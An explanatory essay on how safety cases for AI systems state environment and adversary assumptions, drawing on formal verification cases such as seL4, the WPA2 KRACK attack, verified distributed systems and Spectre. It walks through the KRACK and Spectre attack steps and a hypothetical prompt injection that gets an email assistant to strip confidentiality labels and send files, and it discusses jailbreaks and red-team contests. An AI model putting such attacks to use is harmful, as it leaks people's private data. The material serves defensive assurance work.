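# Stating environment and adversary assumptions in safety cases for AI systems

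## What is a safety case, and what does it assume?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. More recently, AI developers and governments have adopted the method for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Usually the developer writes the case before a major decision such as releasing a model, a reviewer checks it for flaws, and the decision-makers, such as a board or regulator, read the result.

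The conclusion of a safety case holds only if certain assumptions are true about the system's environment, such as who uses it and what it connects to, and about any adversary, meaning a person or system that may be trying to make the safeguards fail. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but does not establish. If an assumption is false, the system can be unsafe even when every test result in the case is accurate. Mathematical proofs about software depend on assumptions in the same way.

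### Definition and origins

Many authors borrow their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence. The Ministry's procedure for equipment projects, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), takes the definition from a defence standard. It defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which shows convincingly, soundly and clearly that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The closing phrase matters most here, because a claim that a system is safe has little content until its author specifies the application and environment. The Ministry's guidance on drawing safety arguments, ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, likewise treats "System X is acceptably safe" as a weaker statement than one that names the operating concept.

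*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had traditionally meant following design rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that such rules did not push developers to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. A safety case makes the developer responsible for that assessment, and the reviewer starts by presuming that the system is unsafe.

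Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components. The objectives define "safe enough"; in their sketch of an AI case, a yearly probability of 10⁻⁷ or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is unacceptable. The argument breaks the objectives down into smaller claims that together imply them. The evidence (test results, expert judgement, reports from outside testers) supports those smaller claims. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument is valid, and it contains most of the assumptions. One example is the assumption that a safeguard resists jailbreaking, which means prompting a model in ways that get round its restrictions. Another concerns how long the argument stays valid. People find better ways to prompt a released model and build software around it, so the sketch includes a buffer for a year of such gains and for some further training. Once the buffer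 is used up, the developer must write a new case. However, the paper also lists stating assumptions clearly as a requirement for the evidence component.

Critics have long complained that safety cases give false comfort, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although practitioners mostly believe they do. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object that much of the literature on frontier AI treats the case as a justification that the developer assembles just before release. They point out that in aerospace, the grounds for calling an aircraft safe are engineering decisions made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the evidence. This criticism is somewhat unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who do ask developers to start the case during design and keep updating it after release.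 But it matters for assumptions, because a team that starts writing the case in the week before launch has no time left to test them.

### One example in two notations

Suppose a law firm wants a language model to read incoming email and draft replies, attaching files where useful. A software filter checks each reply before it is sent. The table sets out a very small safety case for this assistant and shows where each part fits in the two common notations.

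| Part | In the example | Goal Structuring Notation | Claims-Arguments-Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Over the coming year the assistant will send no confidential file outside the firm | Goal (a rectangle) | Claim |
| Argument | Every reply passes the filter, and the filter blocks every file with a confidential label | Strategy (a parallelogram) | Argument |
| Evidence | Log of a trial in which the filter blocked all of 5,000 labelled files | Solution (a circle) | Evidence |
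| Context | "Confidential" has the meaning given in the firm's document policy | Context | No separate element |
| Assumption | Staff label every confidential file; no outsider can get the assistant to strip a label | Assumption (an oval marked "A") | No separate element; enters as a sub-claim without support |

The reference to the document policy is context because it defines what the claim means, so if the firm used another policy, it would be making a different claim. The statement about labelling is an assumption. If it is false, the claim still means the same thing but may be wrong.

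Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) contains its current rules. It defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement" and adds that the claim or strategy is valid only if the assumption is. In the standard's example, the argument that engineers have eliminated every hazard depends on the assumption that they have found every credible one. A safety case writer can attach an assumption to a goal (a claim) or a strategy, but not to a piece of evidence. So if the law firm's trial is useful evidence only because the test files resembled real ones, that assumption must be attached to the claim the trial supports rather than to the trial itself.

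Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is simpler. The consultancy Adelard developed it, and Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes a claim as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the argument as a rule that bridges what "we know or are assuming" and the claim. With only three elements, an assumption sits where a supported sub-claim or a piece of evidence would otherwise sit, and the reader has to notice that nothing stands underneath it. The Ministry's guidance on claim trees is frank about this: it lists facts, assumptions and lower-level claims side by side as things that can serve as evidence. (The word "argument" also shifts between the notations. CAE users mean the link between a claim and its support, whereas Buhl and colleagues follow GSN usage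 and mean the whole hierarchy of claims.)

Authors do not always use the separate symbol for assumptions. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, found that the definitions of a GSN context element allow several readings. The element might assert that the real system matches a document, identify which system the argument is about, or merely point to further reading. Only an assertion can be false and so undermine the claim. Graydon reproduces an example from an earlier edition of the GSN standard, which claims that a system fails less than once in a million years. A context box beside the claim reads "System has no common mode failures". A common mode failure is one cause that disables several parts at once, including backups. Ruling out such failures is a large assumption, and a reader who takes it for background will overlook it.

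Reviewers look for such weak points by listing defeaters. A defeater is a specific reason why a step in the argument might fail, either because the claim is false or because the reasoning behind it does not hold. The negation of any assumption is a defeater ("some staff forget the label"), but a defeater can also challenge the evidence ("all 5,000 test files were in the same format"). Graydon discusses a published example in which the defeater is that a patient might alter an insulin pump. The safety case includes two answers. The first is that patients are generally responsible and nobody has reported tampering. The second is that the pump's internal checks would very probably reveal it. The first answer is much weaker because it assumes good behaviour based on an absence of reports, while the checks would still be there if a patient behaved badly.

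### Accidents and opponents

Safety engineers have mostly dealt with accidents, and security engineers with opponents. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, writes that safety work protects the environment from the system, while security work protects the system from hostile agents or conditions in its environment. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases also developed as separate domains, despite efforts to join them.

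The mathematics also differs when there is an adversary. A hardware engineer can measure how often a valve sticks and use that rate in a calculation, because nobody is choosing when it sticks. This works less well for software, because a bug causes a failure every time its conditions occur, and an adversary can look for those conditions. Suppose the law firm's filter misses one labelled file in 10,000, always because of an unusual format. A test of 5,000 labelled files would miss the flaw about six times in ten. If the assistant mistakenly attaches 20,000 labelled files in a year, the firm should expect about two leaks. But if an outsider learns which format gets through and can get the assistant to use it, every file they ask for will leak, even though the filter and its test results are the same.

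An AI system needs both safety and security analysis because an attack on it and harm from it are often the same event. When an outsider hides an instruction in an email that makes the assistant strip a file's label and send the file, the outsider breaches security and the firm's clients are harmed. Buhl and colleagues' assumption about jailbreaking is likewise a security statement inside a safety case. Khlaaf warns against replacing safety analysis with threat modelling (describing who might attack a system, and how), because threat modelling was never meant to measure the harm a system does to others. She prefers to treat a threat as one kind of hazard within a wider safety assessment. That seems right for AI, provided that assessors don't assign the threat a failure rate as they would for a mechanical part.

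### What a doubtful assumption does to the numbers

A little probability theory shows how much depends on the assumptions. Let *H* be the event that harm occurs during the coming year, and *A* the event that every assumption in the case holds throughout that year. Either *A* holds or it does not, so

$$P(H) = P(H \mid A)\,P(A) + P(H \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

No probability exceeds 1. Replacing *P*(*A*) by 1 in the left-hand product, and *P*(*H* | not *A*) by 1 in the right-hand product, can only make the sum larger. This gives

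$$P(H) \le P(H \mid A) + P(\text{not } A).$$

The probability of harm is at most the probability of harm given that all the assumptions are true, plus the probability that at least one is false.

Suppose thorough testing supports a risk of one in a million if the assumptions hold, and an honest reviewer would put the chance of a false assumption at one in a hundred. The bound on the overall risk is then 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001, or about one in a hundred. Even if more testing of the same sort cut the conditional risk to one in a billion, the bound would still be about one in a hundred.

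The developer can lower the estimated chance of harm by making the assumptions more certain, or by showing that harm remains unlikely even when they fail. If a second safeguard keeps the chance of harm at one in a thousand when an assumption is false, the right-hand product falls from 0.01 to 0.00001, and the total is about eleven in a million. This works only if the second safeguard does not depend on the assumption that failed.

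A long list of assumptions makes a low risk estimate harder to support. The chance that at least one assumption is false is at most the sum of the separate chances, whether or not they are independent, so ten assumptions that each have a one in a thousand chance of being false allow a total of up to one in a hundred. If the objective is 10⁻⁷ a year, as in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, almost any realistic doubt about the assumptions exceeds it unless the developer can also limit the harm that follows when they fail.

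The true risk may be far below the bound, because many false assumptions do no damage. A mislabelled file, for example, may never reach the assistant. But an adversary who works to make an assumption false usually does so to cause the harm, and *P*(*H* | not *A*) may then be close to 1. For most assumptions about people, nobody can measure a figure like one in a hundred as a frequency, so it is a judgement, and reviewers will differ.

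### Tested, untested and unstated assumptions

The law firm can test its assumption about labelling. Suppose a clerk goes through 1,000 confidential files and finds four without a label. The assumption is then false as written, and the firm has to weaken its claim or add a filter that reads the contents of files. If the clerk had found no missing labels, the firm would have had good evidence about those files and weaker evidence about next year's. The Ministry's guidance on claim trees treats it as normal for authors to start with assumptions and use testing and analysis to replace them with evidence during a project.

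The assumption about outsiders is stated but untested. It is also harder to test, because a failed attempt by the firm's own testers shows mainly that those testers failed. But because the assumption is stated, a reviewer can dispute it or assign it a probability. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, a software-industry specification for exchanging assurance arguments, has separate labels for claims the author has assumed and claims that need further support, so a reader can tell whether the author left a claim unsupported on purpose or has yet to finish the argument.

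Then there are assumptions that nobody wrote down. The firm's trial used the model as it was in, say, March, and the whole case relies on the assistant still running that model in November. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications run on models that belong to another company, which may change them without notice. If *U* stands for the unstated assumptions, the trial never measured *P*(*H* | *A*) at all. It measured the risk given *A* and *U* together, and the bound the firm actually has is

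$$P(H) \le P(H \mid A \text{ and } U) + P(\text{not } A) + P(\text{not } U).$$

The firm can argue about the middle term. It will silently set the last one to zero.

Diagrams give limited protection here because, according to the Ministry's guidance, reviewers find it harder to spot what an argument omits than to check what it contains. One remedy, from the Ministry's procedure, is for the project team to keep its assumptions in a separate document, called a Master Data and Assumptions List, and have people with direct knowledge of the subject review it well before anyone drafts the safety case report. At the law firm, a reviewer might be the IT manager, who knows that the supplier replaced the model in June.

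## How do formal proofs state their assumptions, and what happened when these were false?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has some property, usually with a program that checks every step of the proof. The checker rejects any step that relies on an unstated assumption, so engineers have to describe the system's surroundings in a precise language before they can prove much. Formal proofs are therefore useful examples of how to state assumptions exactly. Engineers have also relied on them long enough to discover that some of the assumptions were false.

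### A system, an environment and a property

In its simplest form, a verification problem has a model *M* of some program and a property *P* that the program should have. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the example of a program whose processes use locks to take turns with shared data, where *P* is that they never deadlock (end up all waiting for one another). For programs that react to outside events, engineers often add a description of the environment, which makes their assumptions about it explicit. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, who study how to verify AI systems, use this fuller form in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016). With *S* for the system, *E* for the environment and Φ for the property, the statement to prove is

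$$S \parallel E \models \Phi.$$

The two bars mean that the system and the environment operate together. A run is a complete record of what both of them do. The formula means that Φ is true of every run that *S* and *E* can produce together. A verification tool tries to determine whether the formula holds. If it finds that the formula doesn't hold, it usually produces a counterexample, which is a run where Φ fails.

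*E* rarely describes the real surroundings exactly. Engineers usually "over-approximate", letting *E* do more than the real surroundings can. This errs on the safe side because if *E* permits everything that can really happen, the proof covers every real run, along with some impossible ones. If the real surroundings can do even one thing that *E* excludes, the theorem is still correct, but it doesn't cover the runs in which they do it and may no longer apply to the system in use.

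Letting *E* do anything at all can make a proof impossible. Suppose *S* is a car's emergency brake and Φ is that the car never collides with anything. If the other cars in *E* can behave in any way, one of them can always swerve into the side of this one, and the tool will report a failure that no brake could prevent. The engineers therefore have to exclude some kinds of driving, and each exclusion is an assumption. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* warns that over-approximate models can produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. Classic successes of verification, such as device drivers, involve systems that interact with their environment only through a well-defined interface. A car on a public road lacks such an interface, and proposals for provably safe AI have the same problem.

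### Promises that depend on other promises

Engineers can rarely verify a large system in one piece, so they prove things about its components and combine the results. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they prove that a component keeps a promise provided that its surroundings keep theirs. The usual notation is a triple,

$$\langle A \rangle\; M\; \langle G \rangle,$$

which means that in every run of the component *M* where the assumption *A* is true, the guarantee *G* is true as well. If we treat *M* as the set of runs that the component can take part in, and *A* and *G* as the sets of runs in which those statements are true, the triple is the same as *M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*.

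Take the law firm's email assistant again, and suppose that the firm replaces hand labelling with a program, *M*₁, which labels every file listed in a register of confidential documents. The filter is *M*₂. Let *A* be the statement that the register lists every confidential file, *B* that every confidential file reaching the filter has a label, and *C* that no confidential file leaves the firm in a reply. The rule for chaining the two components is

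$$\frac{\langle A \rangle\, M_1\, \langle B \rangle \qquad \langle B \rangle\, M_2\, \langle C \rangle}{\langle A \rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\, \langle C \rangle}$$

If both statements above the line are true, the one below it follows. Any run of the combined system is a run of both *M*₁ and *M*₂. If *A* is true in that run, the first triple implies that *B* is true in it, and the second triple then implies that *C* is true.

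The firm no longer has to assume that the files have labels, because it has derived this from the completeness of the register. In a safety case, *B* would change from an assumption into a supported claim. *A* is still an assumption, and somebody has to check the register.

The rule works only if what *M*₁ guarantees is the same as, or implies, what *M*₂ assumes. If the labelling program writes its label into the file's properties but the filter looks for it in the file's name, both proofs can be correct and the combination can still leak files. The rule also requires reliance to run one way, as it does here, where the filter relies on the labelling program but the labelling program does not rely on the filter. When two components rely on each other, as AI agents working together might, the proof must also show that neither will be the first to violate its guarantee.

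Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous, because they make everything provable. Suppose the firm assumes that the assistant answers every email within one minute, that a lawyer spends five minutes reading each draft before it goes out, and that at least one email arrives. Each assumption might seem reasonable on its own, but no run satisfies all three, so *A* is the empty set, and so is *M* ∩ *A*. Because the empty set is a subset of every set, the triple ⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*G*⟩ is true for any *G*, including "the assistant never leaks a file" and "the assistant leaks every file", and the checker will report success for both.

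One way to catch contradictory assumptions is to exhibit a run in which all of them are true. Another is to try to prove something absurd with the tool, which should fail. Both checks show only that the assumptions could be true together, not that they are true at this firm. They also don't catch an assumption that restates the guarantee. "Assuming that no confidential file leaves the firm, no confidential file leaves the firm" passes every automatic check, so a human reader has to notice that it is worthless.

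### What an adversary can see and do

An adversary is part of the environment, so a security proof needs an exact description of what the adversary can observe and do. Researchers have developed several ways to specify this.

Noninterference deals with observation. Let *h* be a secret, *l* everything that the observer puts into the system, and *O*(*h*, *l*) everything that the observer sees in return. A deterministic system has the property if

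$$O(h, l) = O(h', l) \quad \text{for all } h, h' \text{ and } l.$$

If changing the secret never changes the view, the observer cannot learn anything about the secret from the view. Whether this condition holds depends on what *O* includes. Suppose a program always prints "done", after one millisecond if a secret bit is 0 and after two milliseconds if it is 1. The program satisfies noninterference if *O* is only the printed text, but it reveals the secret if *O* also includes the time at which the text appears. Choosing *O* therefore means assuming whether the adversary has a clock, although nobody may have stated that assumption explicitly.

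The Dolev-Yao attacker, named after the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, is the standard adversary for protocols that run over a network. It controls the whole network: it reads every message, and it can block messages, replay them or send its own. The traditional version also assumes "perfect cryptography". A ciphertext is treated as a sealed symbol, and the only way to open it is the rule

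$$\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(m, k), k) = m,$$

which requires the key *k*. This attacker has complete power over delivery and none over the cipher. It can't guess a weak key or exploit a pattern in the encrypted data.

Cryptographers who want to prove something about the cipher itself use a game. A referee picks a random key and a secret bit *b*. The adversary submits pairs of messages of equal length, and for each pair the referee encrypts the first message if *b* is 0 and the second if *b* is 1. After as many queries as the rules allow, the adversary outputs a guess *b*′. Its advantage is

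$$\left| \Pr[b' = b] - \tfrac{1}{2} \right|,$$

which is zero for an adversary that tosses a coin. A security proof shows that the advantage is tiny for every adversary with limited computing time and a limited number of queries, usually on the further assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. The permitted queries define the adversary's powers. If the rules also let it ask for the decryption of other ciphertexts, it becomes stronger, and a cipher that was secure in the first game may be insecure in the second. No query in either game asks how long the encryption took.

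The rules can also forbid a query because the cipher would fail if anyone made it. Many ciphers combine the key with a nonce, a number that should be used only once, to generate a stream of pseudorandom bits *F*(*k*, *n*), and then add those bits to the message: *c* = *m* ⊕ *F*(*k*, *n*), where ⊕ adds bit by bit without carrying. If a sender encrypts two messages with the same key and nonce, the stream cancels out:

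$$c_1 \oplus c_2 = m_1 \oplus m_2.$$

If a sender encrypts two messages with the same key and nonce, anyone who intercepts both ciphertexts and knows the first message can compute the second. The security game therefore forbids repeated nonces. This rule is an assumption about the honest sender, even though it looks like a restriction on the adversary. The designers of any product that uses the cipher have to make it true.

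### seL4 and its published list

seL4 is a microkernel, meaning the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and decides which programs may use which parts of memory. Its developers have proved that its C code does only what an abstract specification allows. On some processors they have extended this to the binary code that the machine executes. They have also proved security properties of the specification, which the seL4 project summarises as integrity (no program writes without authority), confidentiality (no program reads without authority) and intransitive noninterference.

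That last property is a version of noninterference for systems where some information has to flow. A policy might let a mail program pass data to an encryption program, and the encryption program pass data to the network, but forbid the mail program from sending data to the network directly. "Intransitive" means that permitting those two steps does not permit the direct route. The Australian research centre NICTA (2013) presented the theorem for seL4's 8,830 lines of C as the first of its kind for a general-purpose kernel. According to the seL4 project, the proofs also rule out whole classes of common programming errors, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. However, not every property has been proved for every platform.

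The developers publish what all this relies on in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The table paraphrases their list.

| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines of hand-written ARM assembly (and a similar amount for other processors) are correct |
| Hardware | The processor behaves as the formal model predicts, stays within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it |
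| Hardware management | The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, so that they do not affect its behaviour |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state |
| Virtual memory | The developers identified every condition needed for the kernel's own memory accesses to behave normally |
| Direct memory access | No other device writes to memory directly, or any device that does so behaves properly |
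| Side channels (confidentiality only) | The hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow |

The seL4 developers check their assumptions about the assembly and boot code by reviewing that code by hand. Anyone who builds a product on seL4 has to satisfy the assumption about direct memory access, either by leaving out devices that write to memory by themselves or by verifying their drivers. NICTA similarly described the assumptions of the information-flow proof as a formal statement of how to configure the kernel so that it enforces a given policy. If a manufacturer ignores these requirements, the kernel is still verified, but the proofs don't apply to the product. On virtual memory, the developers tell readers that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

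The list used to include the compiler, which translates C into machine code. The paper that reported the original proof, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler was correct. The developers later added an automatic tool that checks the compiler's output for the kernel against the C code, so they no longer need this assumption on supported processors. This is an example of the chaining rule, since they proved something they had previously assumed.

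The entry on side channels is odd because the developers state an assumption that they say they know is false. The confidentiality proof is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the hardware model, which include everywhere the kernel stores data but exclude timing. The theorem therefore does not rule out one program slowing another down in a way that depends on a secret. A safety case would do better to narrow the claim to "no program can learn another's secrets from what the kernel stores", because a reader who sees "confidentiality: proved" at the top of a diagram may never reach the seventh item on a list of assumptions.

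seL4's developers argue that assumptions are not limitations, since a complete list reduces what a reviewer has to trust from many thousands of lines of code to a few small, comprehensible pieces. For the 340 lines of assembly this is convincing. It is less so for the statement that the hardware works correctly, which takes one line to write and covers an entire processor that the kernel's developers did not design. They also assume that the underlying logic is consistent and that their proof checker works, and they sensibly advise anyone who is worried about the proof to worry about the other items first. But the argument depends on the list being complete, and the proof checker cannot confirm that.

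### WPA2: two correct proofs with a gap between them

WPA2 is the protocol that has protected most Wi-Fi traffic. When a phone joins a network, the phone and the router exchange four messages, called the handshake, to agree on a key, which they then use to encrypt everything they send. The cryptographer Matthew Green describes the security proofs for the handshake and the encryption in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017). In 2005, He, Sundararajan and three co-authors showed that the handshake yields a strong, secret key even if an attacker tampers with and replays messages. Other researchers had shown that the encryption is secure as long as nonces never repeat. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) reports that the handshake had gone more than a decade without an attack other than password guessing.

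Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens then found one that needed no password. It goes as follows:

1. The router sends the third handshake message. The phone installs the new key, sets its packet counter to zero and replies with the fourth message. From now on the counter supplies the nonce for each packet.
2. The attacker, who is relaying messages between the two, blocks the fourth message.
3. The router concludes that its third message got lost and sends it again, as the Wi-Fi standard requires.
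4. The phone installs the same key a second time and resets the counter to zero. Its next packets use nonces that it has already used.

The attacker can then use the equation for repeated nonces to decrypt traffic. With one of the three encryption methods that WPA2 permits, the attacker can also forge packets in both directions. Radio noise can cause the same reinstallation by accident if it drowns out the fourth message. For most users that would have been a rare nuisance, but an attacker within range can cause it deliberately.

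The false assumption was that no nonce repeats under the same key. The handshake proof guaranteed that the key was secret and that each side knew whom it was talking to, but the encryption proof assumed both a secret key and fresh nonces. Because the guarantee did not imply the assumption, the chaining rule did not allow the two results to be combined, and nobody had written the chain out. *Falling through the KRACKs* says that people looked closely at each part in isolation, but apparently no one looked at the two parts connected. Both theorems survived the attack, which neither extracts the agreed key nor forges a handshake message. But neither theorem was about the private traffic that users wanted.

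Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, examined why the 2005 proof had not exposed the flaw. They identified three simplifications, any one of which would have hidden it. The proof left out the properties of the encryption layer. It also left out all the counters except one, and assumed that this one only ever increases, which is untrue of devices that follow the standard. Finally, it modelled each handshake as a fixed sequence of messages, without the loops that let a device process a message again. None of these simplifications looks like an assumption about an adversary. Any model has to simplify the protocol, but the attack relied on behaviour that this one left out.

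Fixing the protocol took several attempts. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures and argued for them informally. The standards body adopted a slightly different one, and in 2018 the same two researchers bypassed both the proposed and the adopted countermeasures. Cremers and his co-authors then built a much more detailed model. They kept the Dolev-Yao attacker but dropped the assumption of perfect cryptography. In their model, the attacker immediately learns the key if a device ever encrypts two different messages with the same key and nonce, which is deliberately worse than what happens in practice. They therefore had to prove that nonces do not repeat, which previous authors had assumed.

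Without the countermeasures, the model reproduces the attacks. With two of them in place, an automated prover proves that the keys stay secret and that both sides are who they claim to be. These two countermeasures require a device not to reset the nonce of a key it is already using, and to delete the network's shared group key before going into sleep mode. The proof needed about 70 intermediate results.

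Cremers and colleagues also list six assumptions, one of which is that a device sends queued messages in the order it queued them. They exclude side channels and mistakes in particular products. One such mistake, called Kr00k, was already known. It caused some Wi-Fi chips to keep transmitting data after the device had disconnected. Kr00k does not contradict the theorem, because the standard forbids this behavior, but it still affected people whose devices had those chips.

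### Verified programs and the code around them

The WPA2 proofs were about a design, whereas *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined working programs with machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent even when servers crash and messages go missing. The programs were three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The researchers spent more than eight months reading and testing the code, partly with a tool that duplicates and reorders network packets and makes disk operations fail, and found 16 bugs.

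| Where the bug was | Number | One assumption that was false |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and disk) | 11 | The network delivers each update exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashes, the tool reports a failure |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a test program tests what its author intended |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

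Chapar, for example, is meant to provide causal consistency, which means that a user who sees the effect of an event can also see the event. Its algorithm relies on a dependable network, but its servers exchanged updates using UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. The researchers had one client store "NA" and then replace it with "Request". A second client read the request and stored "Reply". When the network delivered the packet containing "NA" again, the server applied it again, and a third client saw a reply to a request that was no longer there. Chapar's developers responded that the system is causally consistent if the communication properties in their model hold. They were right about the theorem, but it is a triple whose assumption was false on the network that the program used.

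Verdi's bugs included mistakes about disks. To save space, its shim layer periodically wrote a snapshot of the data and discarded older records, but it cleared the old snapshot before the new one was safely stored, so a crash between those steps lost both. Another bug appeared when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. A function that helped it catch up, generated from verified code, used so much memory that the program crashed. The proof showed that the function computes the right answer, but the formal model did not include running out of memory. Sufficient memory was therefore an unstated assumption, like the law firm's reliance on an unchanged model.

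The bugs in the specifications and tools meant that a successful proof guaranteed less, though they did not make any of the servers misbehave. In IronFleet, the researchers changed seven lines to disable the code that stops a server from carrying out the same request twice. The altered program still passed verification because the specification did not require this protection. IronFleet's developers confirmed this but disputed that it was a bug, since they had not meant to promise the protection. A test program for Chapar was supposed to check that a photo exists whenever a post about it does, but it checked the post twice instead, so the check could never fail.

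The worst tool bug, like a contradictory assumption, let any program pass verification, even one that asserted a falsehood. IronFleet's package included a prover built for 64-bit machines with libraries built for 32-bit ones, so the prover crashed at startup. Another tool misread the resulting output and reported success. Trying to prove an absurdity exposes this kind of bug, and Fonseca and colleagues included such checks in a testing toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

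The table's zero for protocol bugs is the best evidence in favour of verification. Protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and the researchers searched specifically for errors in them but found none in the verified systems. They also went through a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users to find bugs. Three verified prototypes are also a small sample. Still, the proofs seem to have worked where they applied, and the failures clustered in the few hundred lines connecting verified code to everything else. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three, and the researchers found no bugs in its shim layer. A team with a limited testing budget could reasonably spend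 most of it on this connecting code.

### Spectre and the processor underneath

In January 2018, researchers disclosed a family of processor flaws called Spectre, which showed that many proofs relied on the same false assumption about hardware.

When a program reaches a test such as "if the index is within the table, read that entry", a modern processor saves time by predicting the outcome and continuing before the test is resolved. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results and starts again from the test. The mistaken work doesn't change the program's variables, but some of it leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data.

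To exploit this, an attacker first supplies valid indices until the processor predicts that the next one will also be valid. The attacker then supplies an index far outside the table, and the processor, acting on its prediction, reads a secret byte from elsewhere in memory. The next instruction uses that byte to choose one of 256 locations to load. When the processor detects the misprediction, it discards the results, but the chosen location stays in the cache. The attacker then times a read from each of the 256 locations and works out the byte from which one is fastest.

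Suppose someone had proved that a program never reads outside its table. The theorem would be true for a model in which the processor executes only the instructions the program calls for. Some cryptographers had been more careful and included timing in what an observer can see. They proved that their code's execution path and the memory addresses it uses do not depend on the secret. Spectre could defeat many of these proofs too, because they assumed that an observer sees only the effects of instructions the processor finally keeps, and not of the work it discards.

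Spectre affected only secrecy. It does not make a processor compute wrong answers, so proofs that a program produces the right output still held, as did proofs that one program cannot overwrite another's data. Before Spectre was known, seL4's list already included an assumption about side channels, which applied only to confidentiality, so readers could tell that the theorem did not cover timing.

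To make the assumption true, a kernel would need to close timing channels. It would have to clear every trace that one program leaves inside the processor before the next one starts, then wait until a fixed moment so that the time spent clearing reveals nothing. Researchers found internal state in the x86 and Arm processors they examined that software could neither clear nor switch off, so it could not close some timing channels. seL4's researchers have since been formalising what they would need from the hardware and adding these requirements to the kernel's proofs, but only a processor manufacturer can supply hardware that meets them.

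## How should a safety case describe people who try to misuse the system?

A safety case should describe attackers precisely enough that a reviewer can tell, for any proposed attack, whether the case claims to withstand it. Cryptographers describe attackers for the same purpose, but they can do it in a few lines because they decide what powers the attacker has. A safety case has to describe real people, who differ in what they want and what they can do. "The assistant resists malicious users" is too vague because it could mean a student with a free afternoon or an intelligence agency, and one attempt or a million.

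### What the description should contain

One assumption about the law firm's email assistant is that no outsider can get it to remove a confidentiality label. The table turns this assumption into a description that a reviewer could check.

| Part | Entry for the law firm |
|---|---|
| Attackers and their aims | An opponent in a lawsuit, or someone they hire, who wants one client's files |
| Knowledge | They know which model the firm uses and that a filter looks for labels, but have not seen the filter's code |
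| Observations | They see the replies to their own emails and when each reply arrives, but not the model's reasoning |
| Actions | They can send emails and attachments from any number of addresses, but cannot change the model or the filter |
| Resources | One competent programmer, three months and $10,000 |
| Attempts | At most 10,000 emails a year from all attackers together |

Each entry is specific enough to turn out false. For example, the entry on actions would be out of date if the firm started letting clients upload documents to a shared folder that the assistant reads.

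An attacker's aim determines what counts as a successful attack. Someone who wants one embarrassing reply from a chatbot has to get past its safeguards only once, whereas someone who wants help with a long technical project needs many detailed, correct answers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4, mainly to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After consulting biosecurity experts, Anthropic concluded that most of the added risk came from help with slow processes that require repeated interactions. It therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past a system's safeguards, rather than trying to block every commonly available fact. A test that counted one leaked fact as a failure would not show whether these safeguards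 achieve their purpose.

Attackers' knowledge of the defences tends to grow, because employees leave, researchers publish and users share what they find. A cautious author assumes that attackers know how the safeguards work and relies on secrecy only for things the developer can quickly replace, such as passwords. If the case relies on attackers' ignorance, the author should state that assumption and explain what happens when the secret gets out.

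What attackers can observe matters for the same reason as in a noninterference proof. Attackers learn from a refusal that a particular wording failed. If the filter's error message differs from the model's own refusals, they also learn which safeguard stopped them. Some products show them the model's reasoning too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, in which people attacked AI agents (models that take actions using software tools) while watching a live stream of each agent's reasoning and tool use. If a product hides the reasoning, a test like this gives attackers more information than they would really have, so it errs on the safe side. If the product shows the reasoning but the testers never saw it, the test will overstate the product's safety.

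Attackers can send queries, open new accounts when the developer bans old ones, and sometimes fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples). Anthropic warns that its red-team tests may be difficult or impossible to pass if untrusted users can fine-tune the model without moderation, or if the company releases the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). The assumption that no untrusted user can fine-tune the model is therefore important, and a product team could make it false by launching a feature that allows it.

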